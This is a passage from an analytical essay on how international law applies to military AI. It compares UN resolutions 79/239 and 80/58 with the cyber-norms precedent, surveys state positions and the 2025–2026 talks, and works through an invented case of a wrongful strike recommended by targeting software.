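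The 2013 cyber experts singled out only the UN Charter. No cyber Group of Governmental Experts named international humanitarian law until 2021, and that group added the caveats that Russia and China wanted. Resolution 79/239 names it without those caveats. The resolution also includes human rights law in its central sentence, whereas the 2013 group put human rights in a separate paragraph.

The AI text also covers a longer period. The cyber reports address how states use ICTs, whereas the preamble to General Assembly resolution 79/239 lists eleven stages of an AI system's life, from "pre-design" through testing, sale and procurement to decommissioning. This improves on the cyber model because whether targeting software mistakes a farmer for a fighter depends heavily on what data the developers trained it on and how they tested it. They make those choices long before a soldier uses the software.

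However, the Assembly affirmed only that the law applies "to matters governed by it". Read literally, the phrase is circular, but without it the sentence would imply that IHL governs every software purchase a defence ministry makes in peacetime, which no government believes. The sponsors could include the whole life cycle because the qualifier lets each government decide how much of that cycle the law covers.

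Suppose an army buys software that ranks people as suspected fighters from their phone records. The developers test it on data from an old war in a different country. In a new war, an analyst has a minute to check each recommendation and approves a strike that kills a family. IHL clearly governs the strike. Much less is clear about the steps that led to it:

- **Design and testing.** Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be lawful. A government can argue that software which only makes recommendations is none of these. The United States is not a party to the protocol.
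- **Sale.** The Arms Trade Treaty covers tanks, combat aircraft and missiles, among other things, but does not list software as a category of its own.
- **Collecting the phone records.** Human rights law protects privacy, but governments disagree about whether it applies to military AI at all. India, for instance, accepts no human rights obligations in armed conflict. The International Court of Justice took the opposite view in its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, where it held that the main treaty on civil and political rights does not cease to protect people in wartime.

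A government could therefore vote for resolution 79/239 and still maintain that IHL does not apply to the software until someone uses it in a war. Even for the strike itself, the resolution does not specify what the law requires, including whether a minute's check satisfies the rule of precaution or how often software may be wrong before a commander must stop relying on it.

The Assembly came close to addressing one such question in the preamble, where it was "mindful" that states need safeguards, including measures on "human judgment and control over the use of force". But that wording imposes no obligation, and the operative paragraphs do not mention human control.

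### What governments told the Secretary-General

In the same resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect governments' views on military AI beyond LAWS. His report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025, A/80/78), has an annex with replies from 31 states. A similar exercise on LAWS a year earlier drew 73, and Bruun and colleagues think this suggests that governments have better developed positions on autonomous weapons. The 31 include Russia and China but not the United States, although it had voted for the request.

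In paragraph 57 Guterres calls the Assembly's affirmation "an important baseline", but adds that "important questions on how the law applies remain to be resolved". The cyber experts were in much the same position after 2013. Many governments told him that humans must remain in control and responsible at all times. Others said that concepts such as "meaningful human control" were not defined well enough, and one view was that this concept could hamper legitimate research.

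Paragraph 46 records a more serious obstacle to repeating the 2015 cyber agreement. Several states opposed "the concept of norms, rules and principles of responsible development, deployment or use", and pointed out that it did not enjoy consensus. The eleven cyber norms are norms of *responsible* state behaviour, and experts from Russia, China and the United States all accepted them under that name. Some governments object to the concept for military AI before anyone has proposed a list of norms. Several others want norms, and some of these states see them as a possible basis for later legal commitments. Some states prefer a binding framework from the start, while others see no need for new law at present.

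The opponents of "responsible use" have different reasons. In the First Committee in November 2025, Russia called the idea an exclusively Western approach with criteria unknown to IHL, such as trustworthiness. Iran saw a "selective and restrictive tendency" in it and said no handful of countries should monopolise new technologies. Mexico complained that the sponsors had decided what "responsible" means before UN members could agree on it, and that they resisted clear language on human control. Because Russia fears that the word will restrict its armed forces and Mexico fears that it will help make military AI respectable, a redraft that satisfied one would probably annoy the other.

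### The United States changes its vote

The Netherlands and South Korea proposed a second resolution in 2025, which kept the affirmation and added three days of informal talks in Geneva. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports a First Committee vote of 166 to 5, with five abstentions, on 6 November. UN Transcripts' machine-generated *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025) gives the vote as 163 to 5.

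The committee also voted separately on the applicability paragraph and kept it by 144 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The reservations that delegates explained were mostly about human rights law. India voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph because, in its view, IHL governs armed conflict and human rights law is outside the committee's remit. The United States also rejected human rights law as irrelevant to the topic. Russia, which abstained on the paragraph and voted against the resolution, called it counterproductive to assert that human rights law applies to military AI. None of the three denied that IHL applies.

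Iran came close to denying that existing international law applies to military AI. Its delegate said it would be premature to claim that international law, IHL and human rights law are "fully applicable to AI", and recalled that after 25 years of UN talks on ICT security, states still disagree about how the law applies there. This argument confuses whether the law applies with how it applies. States can disagree for decades about what a rule requires in cyberspace while all accepting that it covers cyberspace. Egypt, which voted yes, wanted stronger wording on the full applicability of international law.

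The United States objected mainly to the UN's involvement. Its delegate said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and that deciding the technology's future at the UN would be a gross violation of national sovereignty. The delegate also warned that the resolution could be a first step towards centralised control of a critical technology and of American forces. The resolution's immediate step was a three-day meeting, which the UN secretariat expected to cost about $78,000. The United States said it would still discuss the subject with other countries outside the UN.

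The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5. China voted in favour. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Bruun and colleagues give the 1 December date and cite a UN press release issued that day. Klare dates the resolution to 5 December, which may be when the UN distributed the printed version; resolution 79/239 also has two dates on its first page, a week apart.

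### Geneva, June 2026

The informal talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Just Security reports that most states wanted a new UN process open to every member, and that many saw an open-ended working group (OEWG), as in the cyber talks, as the obvious form. Several warned that the group would need specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or how to design responsible systems.

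The American absence followed a dispute over the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all UN members and makes recommendations by consensus. Earlier in 2026 the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies, so the commission could meet only informally.

Russia attended and submitted a working paper. It did not object to talks on military AI as long as they worked by consensus, were inclusive and involved all the big powers. Under these conditions, the United States could prevent talks by not taking part. Russia called the REAIM summits, to which it had not been invited, "destructive". Klare describes its representative as adamantly opposed to any binding measures. Russia's preferred forum was the Disarmament Commission. Just Security suspects that this suggestion was mischievous, since the United States had just kept the commission from meeting formally.

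China supported a new UN process and accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. It says it favours a binding instrument on LAWS, but it abstained on the Assembly's LAWS resolution in December 2025. Just Security expects China to be cautious about anything that would quickly constrain its military advantages, which seems right. China risks little by supporting a working group while the United States and Russia are the visible obstacles.

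If states create a working group, its rules of procedure will matter a great deal. The Assembly could set one up by majority vote and let it decide the same way, but the United States and Russia would then have little reason to respect the outcome. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make both more willing to take part, because each could block whatever it disliked. The cyber OEWG worked under that rule, and its final report shows how little legal content can win consensus.

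### Autonomous weapons, again

States could launch a process on military AI in the First Committee, which met in October 2026, but the CCW's review conference would not settle the future of the GGE on LAWS until November. Many governments wanted to know that result before they committed to another body. The Assembly's separate series of resolutions on autonomous weapons kept its large majority in the committee, with 163 states in favour according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

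By then the GGE had spent three years discussing what IHL requires of people who use autonomous weapons, a narrower version of the question that the applicability statement leaves open. Bruun and colleagues report that most members liked the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that IHL already requires such control implicitly. The United States considered it useful guidance for complying with IHL but denied that it was an existing legal requirement.

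Support was also growing for a two-tier scheme that would prohibit LAWS that cannot comply with IHL and restrict the rest. The first tier adds less than it seems to, since using a weapon in breach of IHL is already illegal. Its value would depend on states agreeing which weapons it covers, which they have not done.

The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 CCW parties that they were ready to move to negotiations, though their statement did not specify a binding treaty either. Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations.

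They did not succeed. On 20 November, the last scheduled day, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that Russia was holding up the talks. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments compromised that Saturday by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the text, which leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

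## How far the cyber precedent fits military AI

Explicit references to the cyber reports are rare in the debate on military AI. Of the government replies that UNODA collected for Guterres's 2025 report, none of the first 25 in alphabetical order, from Argentina to Russia, cites the 2013 or 2015 report. Finland comes closest by calling the framework of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace essential to peace, but it does not suggest copying the framework for AI. Egypt wants UN talks on military AI to complement the cyber OEWG. It also warns against competing processes like those on other new technologies, probably alluding to the years when the UN had two cyber groups at once. Iran has made the plainest comparison so far, citing the long cyber dispute in the First Committee.

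Researchers borrow from cyber more readily, but mostly for practical purposes. EU Cyber Direct's *Governance of Disruptive Technologies for International Peace and Security*, a commentary on the first REAIM summit, draws the lesson from cyber that governments need national frameworks and contact points before they can usefully exchange information. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) uses legal reviews of cyber weapons as a guide to reviewing AI. Yang's *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025) recommends organizing the subject around autonomous weapons and AI-enabled cyber operations, so that lawyers can reuse the existing debates on both.

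None of them presents the 2013 sentence as a template for an AI resolution. The parallel is based on similar wording and the involvement of many of the same governments, which doesn't show that the AI diplomats copied the cyber text.

### For and against starting with applicability

The 2013 statement made it hard for states to claim that existing law did not apply to cyberspace. A similar statement on military AI would help less, because few governments claim that military AI is exempt. Yang finds no significant opposition to the view that existing law applies, and Russia told UNODA that states generally accept that existing law, including IHL, applies fully to AI-based weapons.

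Rivals can also agree on such a statement, as Russia, China and the United States did for cyberspace in 2013 and for autonomous weapons in 2019. It also gives later negotiators a starting point. In its reply, El Salvador says it eventually wants binding treaties but thinks the technology is moving too fast for them, so it suggests agreeing on responsible behaviour first and building legal commitments on top. The cyber experts had agreed on responsible behaviour by 2015, but their successors have not yet added the legal commitments.

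The problem is that states can agree that existing law applies and go no further. Russia argues that because existing law applies fully, there are no convincing grounds for new restrictions or for adapting the law, and that even "rules of conduct" would be premature. It wants to keep "meaningful human control", predictability and explainability out of the talks because, in its view, these notions generally have no legal bearing. But other governments use these concepts to try to specify what the law requires of AI. Russia does list ways to control a system, such as limiting its targets, area and operating time, but it would leave the choice to each state.

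Russia argued almost the reverse about cyberspace. In 2020 it complained that the cyber OEWG's draft report exaggerated the principle that existing law applies, without settling who could apply it, how and in which circumstances. It wanted a treaty to settle those questions. The same objection would apply well to resolution 79/239, but Russia did not raise it in its reply on AI. EU Cyber Direct noted the opposite inconsistency in some EU members, which want a treaty on autonomous weapons but favour norms of behaviour in cyberspace. Governments seem to choose between existing law and new rules according to how much each would disadvantage their own forces, rather than by a theory of how law should treat new technology.

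The other weakness is that nobody verifies whether states keep the cyber norms. For military AI other than autonomous weapons, UN members have not even agreed on a list of norms to check.

### Enough law, clearer law or new law

Other states share Russia's view that existing law is enough for now. South Korea, which co-sponsored the AI resolutions, considers it premature to set binding rules or norms before states share an understanding of what responsible military AI is. Lithuania supports norms but warns against excessive restrictions, especially if irresponsible states refuse to accept any. This camp has a fairly good legal argument. India points out that distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to all means of warfare, past, present and future, and a rule written for today's software could be obsolete in a few years.

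France wants to spell out what the existing rules require. It thinks any international process should prioritise respect for existing law by discussing guiding principles and how states put them into practice. The Netherlands agrees that safeguards are needed but rejects a single formula for human control, and argues that more control does not always make AI more responsible. This is plausible, since a ship's defences against incoming missiles may have to react faster than its crew can.

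A general formula for human control is hard to find because, as Liivoja (2025) explains in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, IHL regulates the use of force in depth but does not explicitly address how far a human must intervene in operating a weapon. He suggests that perhaps the best general statement is that people and states must exercise as much control as they need to comply with the law. That is true, but too general to help an officer decide how long to spend checking a screen.

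Iran prefers binding arrangements to norms or political declarations. Mexico, Egypt and Pakistan all want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Pakistan would also negotiate limits on AI around nuclear weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover software that leaves final approval to a person.

### A strike approved in twenty seconds

The best-known software of this kind is Israeli. JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, describes a system called the Gospel that combines different layers of intelligence and suggests potential targets. *Autonomous Decision-Making in Armed Conflict* (Sowemimo, 2026) examines reports that such systems generated targets in Gaza at unprecedented speed. Many details are in dispute, so an invented case is easier to analyse.

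An army's software ranks 300 people a day by how likely they are to be enemy fighters. An officer sees only a name, a score of 87 out of 100, an address and an estimate that three civilians are in the building. After twenty seconds, she approves an air strike. It kills the man, a plumber who had bought a fighter's old phone, and nine other people. Her government voted for resolution 79/239 and is a party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

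The rule of distinction clearly applies. The man was a civilian who took no direct part in hostilities, and it makes no difference that software proposed his name. Under the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but states have not settled how much doubt should rule out an attack. If a score of 87 means that 13 in every 100 such people are civilians, an attacker who relies on the score alone knowingly accepts many errors. The true error rate may also be different, since the developers may have tested the software in a different war. States have never agreed on an acceptable error rate for human analysts either, but analysts seldom express their own unreliability as a number.

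The proportionality test concerns expected harm, so the estimate of three civilians counts rather than the nine who died, unless the officer had reason to distrust the estimate. The resolution leaves open who must weigh that harm against the military advantage. A commander might decide in advance that three civilian deaths are acceptable for any ordinary fighter, leaving the officer only to compare two numbers. Yang doubts that a decision-support system can make the judgement this rule requires, because that judgement depends so heavily on context. South Korea and Indonesia think AI could help with such assessments. Both views could be right, since software may be good at counting the people in a building even if it can't judge the military value of killing one fighter.

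The proportionality rule also applies to each attack separately. If software lets an army find ten times as many targets, the army could kill ten times as many civilians without launching a disproportionate attack. The Netherlands warned UNODA that faster target identification may make conflicts more intense and lethal. But as Liivoja points out, proportionality is a specific limit on collateral damage and does not require armies to minimise every bad consequence of their actions.

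The twenty seconds matter most for precaution. The duty to verify a target extends to whatever is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. If the man had been about to fire a rocket, twenty seconds might have been all the time the officer had. But he was at home, and she hurried because she had 299 other names to get through. A queue that the army itself created probably does not excuse a poor check. The government could still reply that fighters escape when officers take longer, and the applicability statement does not resolve that argument.

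The officer also doesn't need to know how the software works. Liivoja notes that IHL doesn't require a soldier to understand wound ballistics. But he thinks soldiers who don't understand how a system could harm civilians can hardly take constant care to spare them. On that view, the officer needs to know how often the software is wrong in cities like this one.

Someone should have reviewed the software before the war. Even if the government accepts that Article 36 covers a tool that only makes recommendations, there is disagreement, which Yang records, over whether a review must include later versions and the training data. Vestner and Rossi argue in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* that reviews of AI used in targeting must also test compliance with the targeting rules. In this case the reviewers would have to ask whether the software and a hurried officer can together tell a plumber from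 a fighter, which a review of the code alone would not show.

If the strike was illegal, the state is responsible for it and cannot shift the blame to a machine. Criminal responsibility is much less certain. War crimes typically require intent or knowledge, but the officer believed that the man was a fighter, and the commander who set the pace never saw the man's name. In its reply, Russia holds officials responsible for the orders they give, and developers and manufacturers responsible for their own decisions. Singapore's defence ministry considers both developers and users responsible for outcomes, but neither position settles who should stand trial.

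Yang observes that many of the legal problems attributed to AI are traditional ones. Most would remain if a person had compiled the target list. Governments could tolerate vague answers when analysts produced a few names a week, but at 300 names a day, far more people are killed under the same unclear rules.

### Differences between the two fields

The long dispute in the cyber talks over naming international humanitarian law (IHL) barely recurred in the talks on autonomous weapons. In 2017 a Chinese delegate raised concerns about the reference to IHL, but the reply that those talks were about lethal weapons in armed conflict was enough to settle the matter. On this point, the military AI talks start further along than the cyber talks were in 2013.

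A bigger difference is that the cyber reports are largely about what one state does to another through a network, so sovereignty and non-intervention are central. Those rules contribute little to the plumber's case, where the army had already sent aircraft and the AI was one of many steps between the phone records and the bomb. Much of the conduct that matters there happens inside the army's own offices, during testing, procurement and training.

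Cyber norms (f) and (k), which protect power grids and emergency response teams, have no close equivalent for targeting software. Norms on military AI would look more like (g) and (i), under which states protect their own infrastructure and keep their supply chains trustworthy. An exception is Pakistan's proposal to prohibit states from using AI to target nuclear command systems, which would directly commit them to leaving another country's systems alone.

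The fields overlap in AI-enabled cyber operations, where the 2013 and 2015 reports apply directly because the experts did not tie them to a particular technology. Yang expects AI to make attackers harder to identify in these operations, since it can forge the traces investigators rely on. EU Cyber Direct asks whether the human control that states demand for autonomous weapons should also cover autonomous cyber tools, a question it described in 2023 as almost ten years old.

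Attribution is usually the main difficulty after a cyberattack. The victim has the malware on its own machines but may not know who put it there. After an air strike, people generally know whose aircraft it was, but they can't see the score on the officer's screen, the software's error rate or how long the officer spent reviewing the target. The attacking army and its suppliers hold that evidence. Private security firms have exposed many hackers by studying victims' computers, but they could learn little about the software's role from a bomb site.

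Those who hold the evidence tend to stay away from the talks, which is a problem. According to Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026), most of the big technology companies in the sector took no active part in the June 2026 exchange in Geneva, and neither did the United States or Israel. The technology itself gives more reason for hope, because software can log every recommendation and the time each approval took, whereas an officer's hunch leaves no record. The Netherlands suggests that AI could help investigators establish why civilians died. That would work only if armies kept the logs and let investigators read them.

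### Making the statement specific

UNIDIR's *AISE Markers Series Benchmark I* (2026) refers to a need for "operationalization pathways", meaning ways of working out what people should do in practice. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) count voluntary norms and confidence-building measures among existing tools, alongside treaties and export controls. The most promising tools for an applicability statement are national positions, legal reviews and reporting.

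National positions have been the most useful product of the cyber talks, because they show where governments disagree. On military AI, governments have usually published strategies or sets of principles. Liivoja compared seven sets of principles and measures, from the Pentagon's to the REAIM Blueprint, and found that phrases such as "appropriate human involvement" leave as many questions open as they settle. It would be more useful for governments to take a case like the plumber's and state whether the software needed a legal review, what the officer had to check and whether the commander could set in advance an acceptable number of civilian deaths. Norway encourages governments to publish their strategies and policies on military AI, which would be a first step.

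Cyber practice offers more detail on legal reviews, though not all of it transfers well to military AI. The Lieber Institute notes that cyber tools need a weapons review if they can cause harm or destruction in armed conflict. A system that ranks targets could escape review under that test, since it harms nobody until someone launches a strike. Another cyber rule fits commercial AI better: an army should review civilian software when acquiring it for use in conflict.

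It is also hard to decide when a military AI system needs a new legal review. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, calls for one after "significant changes" to a cyber weapon, but not after minor changes that don't alter its operational effects. France takes a similar position on AI and would repeat a review when new components could significantly modify a weapon's effects. But new training data can change whom a system ranks as a fighter even when every component stays the same. Armies would therefore have to keep measuring a system's results and review it again when those results change.

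Germany combines its legal reviews of cyber tools with operational planning. This approach is attractive for AI because lawyers would see the conditions in which people use the software, including any time limit. But armies tend to build a cyber tool for one target, while a ranking system keeps producing new targets. Lawyers could not examine 300 names a day, so they would have to review the procedure and then sample its results. Buchan, a law professor at the University of Reading, argues that a review should also help commanders understand how to use AI lawfully. In the plumber's case, that advice might have included a minimum time for each decision.

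Each state would still judge itself. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, some governments proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons when they negotiated the 1977 protocol, but the idea won little support. There is no sign that governments would be more willing to let foreign inspectors examine their targeting software.

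Reporting would require less of states. Pakistan wants the Secretary-General to publish regular assessments of military AI, including a catalogue of information that states volunteer, and suggests that a UN register might follow. Even Russia sees exchanging information on how states carry out the 2019 principles on autonomous weapons as a way to build confidence. Voluntary reports have the same defect as UNIDIR's cyber survey, because governments describe themselves. They would be most useful if they covered procedures, such as whether a state reviews decision-support software, what triggers a new review, what operators must check and how long the military keeps its logs. A government could report these without revealing how its software finds targets.
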